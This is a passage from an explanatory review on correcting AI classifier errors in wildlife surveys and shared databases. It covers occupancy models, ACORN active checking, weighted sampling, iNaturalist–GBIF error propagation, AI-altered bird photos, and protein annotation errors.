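The team measured success by the overlap between the estimated and true daily patterns, where 1 means they are identical. In a simulated animal active around midday, with false records clustered at night, correction raised the overlap from 0.57 to 0.97. The 0.57 is hard to reconcile with the stated 30% of false records, because the other 70% still follow the true pattern and should keep the overlap at about 0.70 or higher. Whichever figure is right, the uncorrected pattern was badly wrong, with a false peak at night.

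How much an expert has to check depends mainly on when the errors happen. These are the smallest shares of records that brought the average overlap to at least 0.95 in simulations with 2,000 records each:

| Share of records that are false | Errors spread evenly over the day | Errors clustered at night |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| 10% | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| 20% | 0–5% | 10–15% |
| 30% | 0–5% | 15–20% |

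The ranges cover animals with one, two or three peaks of activity. Evenly spread errors need little checking because a flat background of errors is built into the model. Clustered errors can look like a real peak, and only checked records can show that the peak is false. Here, 20% means 400 records, and a much larger project would probably not need to check many more, as with an audit sample.

On real BirdNET records from Florida, checking a fifth of the clips raised the overlap for Cooper's hawk from 80% to 90%, and for the common nighthawk from 93% to 96%. For the gray catbird it fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.8%. Meliane and colleagues attribute the fall to the method, which can overcorrect when errors are rare. But errors were more common for the catbird, with 19.5% of its records false, than for the nighthawk, with 17%. More likely, the catbird's false records came at about the same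 hours as its real ones, so there was little to correct. An ecologist could check when the false records in the checked sample occurred before deciding whether to use the model.

### Supernovae without spectra

Astronomers have applied the same idea to measuring the expansion of the universe, which is central to cosmology. After some adjustments, Type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarf stars, have nearly the same peak brightness, so astronomers can use their apparent brightness to work out how far away they are. Comparing that distance with how much the light has stretched shows how the universe has expanded. Other kinds of supernova are usually fainter, so one included by mistake looks too far away and can make the expansion seem faster.

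The reliable way to identify a Type Ia supernova is to take a spectrum by splitting its light into colours. Each spectrum needs time on a large telescope while the supernova is still bright. The Dark Energy Survey, which used a telescope in Chile, found more than 20,000 supernova candidates, far too many to take a spectrum of each. Its first cosmology results, in 2019, used 207 of its supernovae, all confirmed with spectra. Its 2024 results used 1,635, most of them identified by a classifier that used only how their brightness rose and fell in four colour bands.

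Like the daily-activity model, the team's analysis combined two possibilities for each object. Either the object was a Type Ia, with the probability that the classifier gave it, or it was something else, with a different expected brightness. An object with a 60% probability of being a Type Ia therefore had much less influence on the result than one with 99%. The team had estimated from simulations that contamination from other kinds of supernova was between 0.8% and 3.5%, depending on the assumptions about those kinds. In the 2024 analysis, uncertainty about the classification accounted for less than a tenth of the total systematic uncertainty.

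The analysis estimated that matter makes up 35.2% of the universe's energy, with an uncertainty of 1.7 points. In 2025 the team published a reanalysis that lowered the estimate to 33.0%. When the sample was combined with other measurements, the evidence that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, changes over time also fell, from 4.2 standard deviations to 3.2. These changes came mainly from better calibration of the brightness measurements and had little to do with the classifier, which suggests that the instruments were a bigger problem for this measurement than misidentified supernovae.

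Unlike most ecologists, astronomers could simulate in detail how each kind of supernova should look to their telescope. They needed these simulations because the supernovae that get spectra tend to be brighter than the rest, and so are a poor sample of them. The method will become more important with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which astronomers expect to send out millions of alerts a night about objects that have changed or moved. Only a tiny fraction of these objects can ever have a spectrum taken. Ten times as many supernovae would cut the random error to about a third, but a mistake in the assumed contamination would stay the same size, making it about three times as large relative to the random error.

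### Where the corrections fail

All these methods learn from some records and apply what they learn to others. They go wrong when the two groups differ.

**Checks that are not random.** If the expert in the opening example checks only the images in which the classifier reported the species, a third of those reports prove false and the estimate falls from 12% to 8%. The true share is 9%, because the classifier also missed the species in 1% of images, which the expert did not check. The bias is harder to predict if the expert chooses which images to check. iRecord verifiers, for example, often choose records with good photographs. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, note that the standard form of prediction-powered inference needs checked records that represent the whole collection, although newer versions can handle deliberately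 chosen records.

Applying one overall correction can create false differences between sites when error rates vary. Suppose half of the 100,000 images come from forest and half from farmland, and the species appears in 9% of the images from each. The classifier falsely reports the species in 1% of forest images and 7% of farmland images, because a look-alike lives on farmland, and it misses the species in 1% of the images from each habitat. It therefore reports the species in 9% of forest images and 15% of farmland images. Subtracting the overall correction of three points gives the right average, but it gives 6% for forest and 12% for farmland, so the species seems twice as common on farmland when it is equally common in both.

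The expert could avoid this by checking 500 random images from each habitat and correcting each habitat separately, though the intervals would be wider. That works for two habitats, but a survey of 200 sites would need a separate sample for each site. Katsis and colleagues had to assume the same false-report rate everywhere in all their false-positive models, and most surveys require the same assumption.

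Uneven detection can also bias the estimates of occupancy models, even when there are no false reports. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) simulated birds that move around their territories, so that some are usually near the recorder and others seldom are. Depending on the model and conditions, estimated occupancy ranged from 94% too low to 400% too high. In one illustration, a species lived at 50% of sites in one landscape and 80% in another, where it was much harder to detect at some sites than at others. With two visits per site, the records from the two landscapes looked almost identical, and the ordinary model estimated 50% and 52%. Ten visits raised the second estimate to 64%, still well short of 80%. False-positive models have a similar problem, because the few reports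 from a site may be errors at an empty site or detections of a distant bird.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a correction for conditions that change over time, using images of particles from an underwater camera at Woods Hole. A classifier separated plankton from debris. The team had expert labels for 2013 and wanted to estimate the amount of plankton in 2014, when its share of the particles had changed. They assumed that the classifier would make the same kinds of mistake on each type of particle in both years, and used the 2013 labels to measure how often it did.

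If a classifier looks for one species with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, and the species is in a share *p* of the images, the classifier reports it in *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of them. Solving for *p* gives (reported share − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). In the opening example, *r* is 89% and *f* is 4.4%. If the classifier reports the species in 20% of images the next year, the formula gives about 18.5%, whereas subtracting the first year's three-point overcount would give 17%. The formula is right only if *r* and *f* are still the same, and a new camera model or a newly arrived look-alike would change them. Detecting such a change requires checking some of the new images.

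The methods usually treat the expert's answer as the truth. If the expert in the opening example accepts a quarter of the classifier's false reports, perhaps because the suggested name was on the screen, the corrected estimate is 10% instead of 9%. This estimate is worse but looks more precise, because the expert and the classifier now agree more often, which lowers the standard error from 0.71 to 0.64 percentage points.

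In *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) built a model that allows for errors by both the classifier and the people scoring images. They studied the body condition of white-tailed deer in North Carolina, scored from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump). The classifier scored 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, which would have taken people more than five months. The model assumes that each deer has a true score that nobody observes directly, and it estimates how the classifier's scores and each person's scores differ from it. For example, one person may tend to rate deer as fatter than another does.

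This is a more realistic way to treat human labels, but the survey had only 92 of them, and no more than one person scored any image. That leaves very little information about each person's habits. The classifier is not independent of human scoring either, because its developers trained it on 2,869 hand-scored images, and it may have learned the scorers' habits.

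## Which records should be checked when the goal is a scientific estimate?

When the aim is to estimate how many sites a species lives at, an expert with time for only a few dozen checks can waste them by starting with the records the classifier is least sure of. Those records are the most likely to be wrong, so checking them first makes sense when the aim is to name as many records correctly as possible.

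Suppose an expert has confirmed bitterns in nine clips from one marsh, and a tenth clip has a 50% chance of containing one. At a second marsh nobody has confirmed a bittern, and an occupancy model gives a 30% chance that the species lives there. If it does, an unchecked clip from that marsh has a 50% chance of containing a bittern, so the clip's chance of containing one is 15% overall. The tenth clip from the first marsh is more uncertain, but checking it cannot change the conclusion that bitterns live there. Checking the clip from the second marsh would raise the chance of occupancy from 30% to 100% if it contains a bittern, or lower it to about 18% if it does not.

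### Expected information gain

Statisticians can put a number on this difference using entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question where the chance of "yes" is *q*, the entropy in bits is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain from a check is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the check:

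gain = *H*(*φ*) − [*q* *H*(*φ* | yes) + (1 − *q*) *H*(*φ* | no)]

Here *φ* is what the researcher wants to know, *H* is its entropy, and *q* is the chance that the expert finds the species in the record. At the second marsh, the entropy of the occupancy question is 0.88 bits. A "yes" would reduce it to 0 and a "no" to 0.67, so the expected entropy after the check is 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 0.67 = 0.57 bits. The gain is therefore 0.31 bits, compared with zero at the first marsh.

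The result depends on what *φ* includes. The tenth clip would still give a little information about how often bitterns call where they live, which helps the model interpret silence at other marshes. BALD, an established method, measures information about all of a model's parameters, so it can favour data of limited relevance, as Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. They got better predictions by measuring the information gained about the predictions themselves.

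### How ACORN chooses

In September 2026, Haucke and colleagues applied this idea to wildlife surveys with a method called ACORN (Active Continuous-Score Occupancy Modeling). In ACORN, *φ* includes the probability that each site is occupied, how conditions such as elevation and tree cover affect occupancy, and how conditions such as the time since sunrise affect detection.

ACORN uses an occupancy model in which a visit to an occupied site detects the species with probability *p*. For an unchecked visit, the classifier's score adjusts this probability. Like earlier score-based models, ACORN fits one bell curve to the scores of visits with the species and another to the scores of visits without it. At an occupied site, the log-odds that the species is in the record are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the natural logarithm of the score's likelihood under the first curve divided by its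 likelihood under the second. For example, if *p* is 20% and the score is six times more likely with the species than without it, the odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%. Once an expert checks the record, their answer replaces the score.

Earlier score-based models fitted the score curves and the occupancy model together. ACORN fits the curves first, using only the scores and the expert's answers, and the occupancy model cannot then change them. It does this because real scores do not follow two neat curves. For example, on camera-days labelled as having no impala, SpeciesNet's raw impala score averaged 6.74 at sites where impala lived and 5.00 at sites with no record of them. Some of the labels were wrong, and the classifier may also have associated certain backgrounds with impala. Fitting everything together can shift the score curves to explain such a pattern, which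 changes the occupancy estimates, which shifts the curves again.

In 30 simulated surveys where scores rose with a habitat variable, separating the two steps improved the estimate of how habitat affects occupancy but made predictions for individual sites worse.

For each record, ACORN calculates how its estimates would change if the expert answered "yes" or "no", then ranks the records by expected gain. It starts with the highest-scoring records until the expert has confirmed the species once, because it needs a true detection to anchor the upper score curve. In the tests, it then chose five sound recordings or 25 camera-days at a time and refitted the model after each batch, which took about 12 seconds.

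### Fifty birds and 25 camera-trap species

Haucke and colleagues tested ACORN on 1,302 recordings, typically ten minutes long, from 104 forest sites in eastern North America, and on a public collection of camera-trap pictures from around the world. They modelled 50 bird species and 25 camera-trap species separately, and simulated expert checking by revealing existing labels. The benchmark was an ordinary occupancy model fitted to all the labels.

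The table shows the median number of checks per species needed to match the benchmark. To count as a match, site probabilities had to be within 10 percentage points of the benchmark on average for sound and within five for images. The effects also had to lead to the same conclusion as the benchmark (positive, negative or unclear) for every condition.

| What had to match | Random checks | Highest scores first | ACORN |
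|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: site probabilities | 305 | 130 | 35 |
| Sound: ranking of sites | 100 | 25 | 15 |
| Sound: effects on occupancy | 400 | 175 | 60 |
| Sound: effects on detection | 165 | 35 | 45 |
| Images: site probabilities | 375 | 125 | 50 |
| Images: ranking of sites | 200 | 75 | 50 |
| Images: effects on occupancy or detection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ACORN, the expert had to check a median of at most 60 recordings or 50 camera-days per species, compared with up to 175 and 125 when checking the highest scores first. Up to half the species needed more than these medians. BALD used the same scores but needed up to 105 and 75, which suggests that choosing records to estimate the ecological quantities helps.

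The results in all three columns also benefit from the unchecked scores. Averaged over the four measures, agreement with the benchmark before any checks was 0.74 for sound and 0.89 for images, compared with 0.44 and 0.42 for a model that ignored the scores. The zeros in the last row mean that, for the typical camera-trap species, the scores alone led to the same conclusions as the benchmark about every effect. This is less impressive if many of the shared conclusions were "unclear", because two "unclear" results count as a match.

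ACORN's advantage over checking the highest scores first came mostly early in the process. Over the first 100 checks, its agreement was 4.8 percentage points higher for sound and 2.4 points higher for images, but over the whole process it was only about one point higher for each. The highest-scoring records provide confirmed detections, which are scarce and valuable, but after a while they repeat information the model already has.

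Checking the least certain records worked poorly on sound. Over the whole process, its agreement was 5.7 points below ACORN's, hardly better than random checking, which was 6.5 points below. On images, it was only 1.4 points below. In the first 100 sound checks, 58% of ACORN's choices came from sites where nobody had yet checked a recording, compared with 38% for the least-certain policy. The model's average confidence in predicting the expert's answer was also higher for ACORN's choices, at 89%, than for the least-certain policy's, at 71%. ACORN thus achieved higher agreement by choosing easier records.

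### How much time this saves

Haucke and colleagues estimate that ACORN cuts expert time per species from 217 hours to 10 for audio, and from about 125 hours to 3.5 for images. They assume that a minute of audio takes a minute to check and that an expert can look at 500 images an hour.

The 10 hours of review cover only one species, so reviewing 50 species separately would take 500 hours. An expert who listened to all 1,302 recordings could note every bird in them, which would cover all 50 species in 217 hours or somewhat more. ACORN therefore saves the most time in a study of one or a few species. To save time in a survey of a whole bird community, the expert would need to note every species in each chosen recording and reuse those notes.

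Experts can save more time by checking only the highest-scoring moment in each record. For camera traps, looking at one picture per camera-day cut the number of images 64-fold and hardly changed the early results. For sound, listening to the best five seconds cut the audio 120-fold, but agreement with the benchmark reached only 0.90 after all 1,302 recordings, compared with nearly 1 for full listening. This shortcut marks a whole recording as empty if the top clip contains no bird, even though the classifier may have given a real call a lower score. Katsis and colleagues had good results from high-scoring clips of howler monkeys, but howls are much easier for a classifier to pick out.

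### What the tests leave open

The tests covered only the most common species in each collection. The rarest bird tested was present in 20 recordings, and the rarest camera-trap species on 41 camera-days. Haucke and colleagues left out rarer species because they are difficult to model even with complete labels. For a very rare species, the expert might use up all the available time on the initial search for one confirmed detection.

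The benchmark is itself an occupancy model, so a close match shows only that ACORN gets the same answer as full labelling from fewer checks. If birds are harder to detect at some sites for reasons the model leaves out, both methods would give the same wrong answer. Any mistakes in the labels would also affect the benchmark.

ACORN also may not find the best 60 records to check, because it chooses the batch that looks best at each step and uses approximate calculations. Larger batches make it less responsive. After 20 sound checks, site probabilities differed from those under single checks by an average of 3.5 points with batches of five and 10.2 points with batches of 20.

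### When to stop checking

In a real survey there is no fully labelled benchmark, so the researcher needs another sign that further checks are no longer worthwhile. Haucke and colleagues compared three rules:

- Stop when a standard diagnostic shows that the model-fitting software has settled on an answer.
- Stop when the best remaining record offers only a small fraction of the starting gain, two rounds in a row.
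- Stop when the estimates move by only a small fraction of their starting movement, two rounds in a row.

The diagnostic was the least useful of the three rules because it shows whether the software has fitted the current data properly, which can happen long before the ecological conclusions stop changing. The other two rules gave a better trade-off between checks saved and agreement lost. Neither has a universal threshold, so a researcher has to weigh the cost of expert time against how stable the conclusions need to be. The number of checks can then differ between species.

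An estimate can also stabilize at a wrong value. Both of the better rules use the model to predict whether another check would matter, so following them cannot show that the model is unsuitable.

### Uneven checks without bias

ACORN relies on its model because the records it chooses do not represent the rest. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to choose records unevenly and still get an unbiased estimate, even with a poor classifier. Each record is checked at random with its own probability *π*, which is higher where the classifier is more likely to be wrong. If *c* is the classifier's answer and *x* the expert's, an unchecked record contributes *c* to the average and a checked one contributes *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*π*. An error found in a record that had a 1% chance of being checked therefore counts 100 times, because it stands for about 100 similar errors, most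 of them unchecked. If every record has the same probability, the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference.

In the earlier example of 100,000 images, the classifier reports a species in 12% and disagrees with the expert on 5%. Suppose its scores divide the images into 20,000 doubtful ones, of which 21% are wrong, and 80,000 confident ones, of which 1% are wrong. The best plan checks each image with a probability proportional to the square root of its expected error rate, so a doubtful image is 4.6 times as likely to be checked as a confident one.

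| How the expert spends 1,000 checks | Doubtful images | Confident images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 800 | 0.71 points |
| Best uneven plan | 534 | 466 | 0.55 points |
| Almost all on doubtful images | 980 | 20 | 1.81 points |

Random checking would need about 1,700 images to match the best plan. Even in that plan, almost half of the checks go to images the classifier is confident about, because there are so many of them and they contain 800 of the 5,000 errors.

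The last plan is much worse than random checking. Each confident image has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being checked, so finding a single error among them moves the estimate by four percentage points. About four times in five, the expert would find no such errors and the estimate would include none of them. If the expert checked only doubtful images, no weighting could fix the estimate, because the confident ones would have had no chance of selection. The same problem affects a project that checks records in order, starting with the least certain.

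Overconfident scores make a project more likely to choose a poor sampling plan. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) showed this in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* with an election survey, where uneven sampling based on a poorly trained model did worse than random sampling. They blend the two, using an initial batch of checked records to decide how much of each to include. In their tests on surveys and text, the blend was essentially never worse than either plan alone.

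The savings vary by problem. To study whether cells modify proteins more often in parts without a fixed structure, Zrnic and Candès needed 20–25% fewer labels than they would have with random sampling and the same AlphaFold predictions. In a study of age and income in census data, they saved over 60%. *DISCount* (2023) applies a similar idea to counting objects in large image collections, using a detector to guide which images people screen. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to statistics calculated from pairs or larger groups of records.

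These methods suit an average over records, such as the share of images with deer. They do not directly cover the share of occupied sites, because how much it helps to check one record depends on what the expert has already found in other records from the same site.

### Matching the checks to the aim

| Aim | Records to check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's error rate | Random sample, or uneven sample with known chances | Few checks of rare species |
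| Total or average | Uneven sample with known chances, including confident records | Overconfident scores |
| Share of occupied sites, or habitat effects | Records with the highest expected information gain | Unsuitable occupancy model |
| Trend over time | Separate sample for each period, chosen by the same rule | Error rates that change between periods |
| Finding a rare species | Highest scores first | True records with low scores |
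| Better training data | Varied records first, doubtful ones later | Labels that misstate the error rate |

To estimate a trend, the expert has to check records from every period, because the classifier's error rates can change over time. ACORN does not estimate trends, because it assumes that occupancy stays constant within one season.

In a search for a rare species, one confirmed record may be enough, so the expert should start with the most likely candidates. But finding nothing among the top 100 is weak evidence that the species is absent, especially if the classifier was trained on few examples.

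Choosing records to improve a classifier is called active learning, and the usual approach is to check the least certain ones. McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026), in *BioDCASE*, report a competition in which teams chose up to 500 five-second clips from each of three collections of bird sounds and one of whale calls. The organisers trained the same small classifier on each team's choices and scored its average precision across species as the labels accumulated. Choosing clips at random scored 0.401, choosing the least certain clips scored 0.408, and choosing clips as different as possible from those already labelled scored 0.464. The winning method started with varied clips, added uncertain ones once the classifier became more confident, and scored 0.507. Its advantage over random choice ranged from 8% on the whale calls to 67% on recordings from the Sierra Nevada in California.

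Labels chosen this way exaggerate the classifier's error rate, so testing it requires a separate set of labels. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies and found few, if any, that counted the extra labels needed to test the finished classifier. Experts can also take much longer to label doubtful records than clear ones, so a method that needs fewer labels may save less time than the reduction in labels suggests.

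McEwen, Zhang and Stowell recommend dividing the expert's time in advance between training the classifier and testing it, and using a separate representative sample for the tests. They also want projects to record how they selected each label, because the labels often outlast the classifier. Without that information, a later user could mistake cases chosen for their difficulty for a representative sample.

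## What happens when unchecked identifications enter shared databases?

Once a project shares its records, other researchers can put them in range maps and developers can train classifiers on them. A wrong identification then exists in several places, and correcting the original does not correct the copies.

### From iNaturalist to GBIF

Callaghan and colleagues report that citizen science platforms supplied at least 80% of the wildlife records recently contributed to GBIF. iNaturalist exports its Research Grade records to GBIF each week, but only those with one of three open licences. New accounts get one of these licences by default.

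Suppose two users give a moth the same wrong name in March. The record reaches Research Grade and goes to GBIF with the next export. In June a specialist persuades both users to change their identifications, and the new name goes to GBIF in a later export. If the users had disagreed instead and the record had lost Research Grade, it would no longer have qualified for export.

A researcher who downloaded the data before an identification was corrected still has the wrong name. GBIF gives every download a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets readers of a paper find the same records, including any errors. GBIF keeps each file for at least six months and gives priority to those cited in publications. It may delete the others, but it keeps a description of the query. Running the query again gives the corrected names but perhaps not the same records, because observers can delete their records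 or change the licence.

iNaturalist's programming interface can return only the records that have changed since a given date, so updating an old dataset is not difficult. But somebody has to decide to do it. Authors of environmental impact reports also use iNaturalist data, and few of them are likely to return to a finished report because a moth has a new name.

Names can also change without anyone looking at the photograph again. iNaturalist's volunteer curators revise its list of species daily, and the site does not keep old versions. GBIF matches each incoming name to its own list and may accept a similar spelling or a broader group if it finds no exact match. It recently replaced its main list with one from the Catalogue of Life, an international index of species. Two downloads of the same records may therefore differ even if nobody has revised an identification.

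### Who made the identification, and did anybody check it?

Most publishers send data to GBIF in Darwin Core, a standard set of column names. The column "identifiedBy" lists the people, groups or organisations who assigned the name, according to GBIF's *Occurrence download formats*. TDWG's *dwc:identificationVerificationStatus* (2011) defines another column, which records how far somebody has verified the identification. A third, "basisOfRecord", separates human observations from machine observations, but it describes how the record was made, so a plant photographed by a person and named by an app can still be listed as a human observation.

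Shared records often omit who identified a specimen and whether the identification was verified. In one GBIF download of about 4.5 million museum records, 88% named no identifier and more than 99.9% had no verification status. Analysts therefore cannot separate the checked records from the rest, even though a curator may have closely examined some of the specimens decades ago. Other descriptive fields are also patchy, with only around 7% of records across all of GBIF describing the habitat and 9% giving the life stage.

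The NBN Atlas requires a verification status for every record and uses the same "correct" and "considered correct" labels as iRecord, so users can leave out the "considered correct" records, which experts accepted only because they were likely. On GBIF, publishers manage the quality of their data, GBIF flags common problems automatically, and users do the final cleaning. The automatic checks are unlikely to catch a misidentified moth with a valid name, date and place, so users have to find it themselves.

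iNaturalist keeps a full history of every identification, but GBIF downloads leave it out. In *Add the field "Identified by" in INat*, a forum user took GBIF's identifier column to hold the name of the first person to propose the identification that others then accepted, and wondered whether "iNaturalist.org" would be a better entry. Neither entry shows whether one other person agreed or ten did, or whether the first person accepted a suggestion from the image model. Researchers who need to know have to get the history from iNaturalist directly.

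When software makes an identification, its name alone is not enough to tell which version of the model was used. iNaturalist's new phone app, for instance, included version 2.17 of the image model until iNaturalist updated it to version 2.20 in January 2026, but suggestions from the server always came from the newest version. Two people who photographed the same beetle on the same day could therefore have received suggestions from different versions.

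In *Handling Machine Observation Data*, Heikkinen and Morris (2024) list fields for Finland's national biodiversity database. These include the model and its version, a confidence score between 0 and 1 (preferably calibrated), a link to the original sound or image file, and a verification status of "none", "spot checked" or "full verification by experts". They prefer a unique code for each model because people write the name of the same BirdNET version in different ways. In *What or who is the agent?*, a discussion among people who manage such data, one participant described trying to persuade colleagues to enter the person or the algorithm in "identifiedBy". *Ten rules for robust taxonomy in ecological datasets* recommends documenting who identified each organism, where and when, since even one person may name the same species differently at different times.

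### The training loop

iNaturalist users name photographs, and iNaturalist trains its image model on them. The model then suggests names to the next users, who accept some of the suggestions, and their identifications help train the next version. Photographs on GBIF also serve as training material for other species-recognition models, so a wrong label can end up in software that iNaturalist has nothing to do with.

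Such a loop can remove errors as well as make them grow. Suppose people who judge a difficult moth for themselves misidentify it 10% of the time, always as the same look-alike. Half of all users accept the model's suggestion without judging, and the model suggests whichever name is on most of the existing photographs of the moth.

| Existing photographs with the wrong name | Model suggests | New records with the wrong name |
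|---|---|---|
| 40% | Right name | 5% |
| 60% | Wrong name | 55% |

Without a model, 10% of the new records would be wrong in both cases. In the first, the suggestions halve the error rate. In the second, the wrong name keeps its majority, so the next model will learn it too. In general, if a share *a* of users accept suggestions and the others are wrong at rate *e*, a wrong name that has a majority will keep it if *a* + (1 − *a*)*e* is above one half. With *e* at 10%, that happens when more than about 44% of users accept suggestions.

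This leaves out the people who later correct records, who are the main reason to expect less trouble in practice. It also leaves out photographs of the look-alike. If the model cannot tell the two moths apart, it will tend to suggest the more common one, even when most photographs of the rarer moth are labeled correctly.

The evidence that iNaturalist's loop amplifies errors is indirect. People do copy names they have been shown, and the mislabelled ferrets in ImageNet show that a wrong label can survive checking and end up in test data. But iNaturalist's validators judged a smaller share of Research Grade records incorrect in December 2025 than in January 2024, which would be unlikely if errors were growing quickly across the whole site. That result is weak evidence about rare insects, and it would not reveal a mistake that a whole group of identifiers shares. The site's records also don't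 show which users accepted a suggestion without judging it.

Species missing from the model's list may be affected most. The model cannot suggest a species until that species has enough photographs to be added to the list. Until then, users who rely on the suggestions will label some of its photographs as a look-alike species, which delays its addition.

Breaking the loop requires some labels that do not depend on the model. iNaturalist could ask specialists to identify the organisms in a random sample of photographs without seeing the model's suggestions or anyone else's identifications, then test each new model on that sample. Developers who train on GBIF images could leave out names that only software has assigned, but publishers leave blank the columns that would show which names those are.

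### Pictures that AI has altered

In July 2026, Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues including iNaturalist staff warned that AI-made and AI-edited images could contaminate the records of citizen science platforms. Their letter, "Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI", appeared in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*.

The main case in the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* is a photograph from Brazil that a user uploaded to iNaturalist. It appeared to show a red-winged blackbird, a common North American species never before recorded in Brazil. The bird was really an epaulet oriole, which is common there. According to the article, the photographer had asked an AI program to make the picture "look better", and the program had given the oriole parts of a blackbird.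 iNaturalist has since hidden the image.

Lees and colleagues reproduced the effect with another photograph of an epaulet oriole. They asked Google's Gemini 3 to "make this look better" and got an almost perfect image of a red-winged blackbird, which they expected to fool expert ornithologists and image classifiers. They also had Gemini invent a blackbird from a written description. eBird shows the pictures, and the only obvious fault in the invented bird is that it may have fewer than 12 tail feathers.

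The oriole probably became a blackbird because blackbirds are much more common in the pictures that such models learn from. An image generator draws a new picture that fits the photograph and the request, without first identifying the bird. For *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), the Chinese science outlet Guokr (果壳) asked two AI tools to sharpen its own photograph of a black kite seen from behind, and both added a head that had been hidden from the camera. When two tools edited a photograph of a bulbul with dark brown eyes, one gave it a yellow iris and the other a red one. Telling one of the tools the species improved the eyes, but the tool then extended the red patch under the tail down to the legs.

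Small changes are harder to notice. An example on eBird's policy page shows a grasshopper sparrow with food in its bill. The AI-enhanced version has no food, a false lower bill, and a dark stripe beside the throat that many other sparrows have and grasshopper sparrows lack.

Some pictures show animals that never existed. Ryan, in *The Creatures Born From Code*, describes a picture of a willow tit at a bird feeder in north-east Scotland, where the species is extremely rare. Lees recognised it as a fake from the bird's deformed feet and beak. Kris Anderson, a mantis specialist, has documented two invented mantises on iNaturalist. The first had impossible anatomy, but the second was much more believable. Anderson (2026), in *Synthetic Species in Practice*, concludes that such images may fool non-specialists.

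Nobody knows how common these AI images are. Moderators have found hundreds on the main databases, according to the letter, which warns that "some or even many such images may go undetected" (quoted in Hawking 2026, *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*). Users have flagged about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, or roughly two in a million. Even if they had found only one in a hundred, the true share would be about 0.02%, far below the 1% or so of Research Grade records that validators judge incorrect. For now, ordinary misidentification is probably the much larger problem. But a low overall rate doesn't protect a claim that rests on a single photograph, such as a first record for a country.

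### Why a doctored photo gets past reviewers

A reviewer normally compares the name with the picture. If someone labels a real photograph of an oriole as a blackbird, a careful reviewer can see the mismatch and correct it. But if the software has altered the photograph so that the oriole looks like a red-winged blackbird, the picture matches the wrong label, and a reviewer who reads the picture correctly will still confirm the wrong species.

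When software has altered a photo, adding reviewers does not help, because every reviewer and classifier sees the same false evidence. Clues to the error have to come from outside the picture. The Brazilian record was thousands of kilometres outside the reported species' range, which is a reason to look more closely. If the software had changed the oriole into another local bird, the record would probably have seemed ordinary.

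The platforms have responded with rules on editing and ways to label images that break them. The rules differ in places:

| | eBird | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI noise reduction in photos | Only at very low levels | Acceptable |
| AI upscaling of photos | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Removing a branch or replacing the sky | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Cleaning up sound | No noise reduction of any kind | Filters that isolate a sound are acceptable |
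| Image made wholly by AI | Visible only to the contributor and staff | Platform replaces it with a notice |

A recording that iNaturalist accepts may get an "Over-edited" tag on eBird. The tag leaves the photo or sound public but marks it as less reliable. eBird can also hide all the records of people who repeatedly break the rules.

iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* explains that flagging an image as AI-generated moves the whole record to "casual" grade, which keeps it out of the export to GBIF. If someone has altered a real photograph too much, iNaturalist asks users to vote on whether the evidence is accurate. It also asks them to assume good faith, because many people join without knowing that their photos count as scientific evidence.

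Both systems depend on somebody noticing a problem. Some AI images carry an invisible mark called SynthID. But a user in *AI edited vs AI generated images* points out that the mark does not show whether the software invented the bird or only removed a twig. Lees wants the platforms to authenticate images and check their metadata, the details a camera stores with each photo. eBird already asks contributors to preserve these details and says it may need them to verify images in future. For now, a reviewer who doubts a rare record can ask for the original file.

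Altered images can also affect the training of identification software. The Macaulay Library at Cornell archives eBird's photographs and recordings, which are also used to train Merlin, a popular bird identification app. A few fakes among thousands of blackbird photographs would hardly change Merlin, but they could affect how it identifies a species with only a few dozen pictures.

### What happened to protein databases

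Biochemists have dealt with copied errors for much longer than ecologists. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence far faster than they can find out what it does. UniProt, the main public protein database, is therefore split into Swiss-Prot, whose entries curators review by hand using published experiments, and TrEMBL, whose entries are annotated by software. In early 2025, Swiss-Prot had about 573,000 entries and TrEMBL about 250 million, or more than 400 automatic entries for each reviewed one. UniProt has since been cutting TrEMBL back to a less repetitive set of reference species.

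Automatic methods usually look for sequences similar to a new protein's and assign it their function. This often works, because related proteins tend to have related functions. It fails when a small change at the site of the chemical reaction gives the protein a different function but leaves most of the sequence the same.

Errors can build up as software copies identifications from one database entry to the next. Suppose an experiment shows that protein A breaks down a certain sugar. Software assigns that function to B, which shares 70% of its sequence with A, and then to C, which shares 70% with B. C may share only half of its sequence with A, and nobody has tested B or C. If 5% of copies introduce an error that nobody corrects, only about 60% of proteins ten steps from an experiment will be labeled with the right function. A biochemist who searches for a sequence like C may find hundreds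 of entries that agree, all copied from the same experiment.

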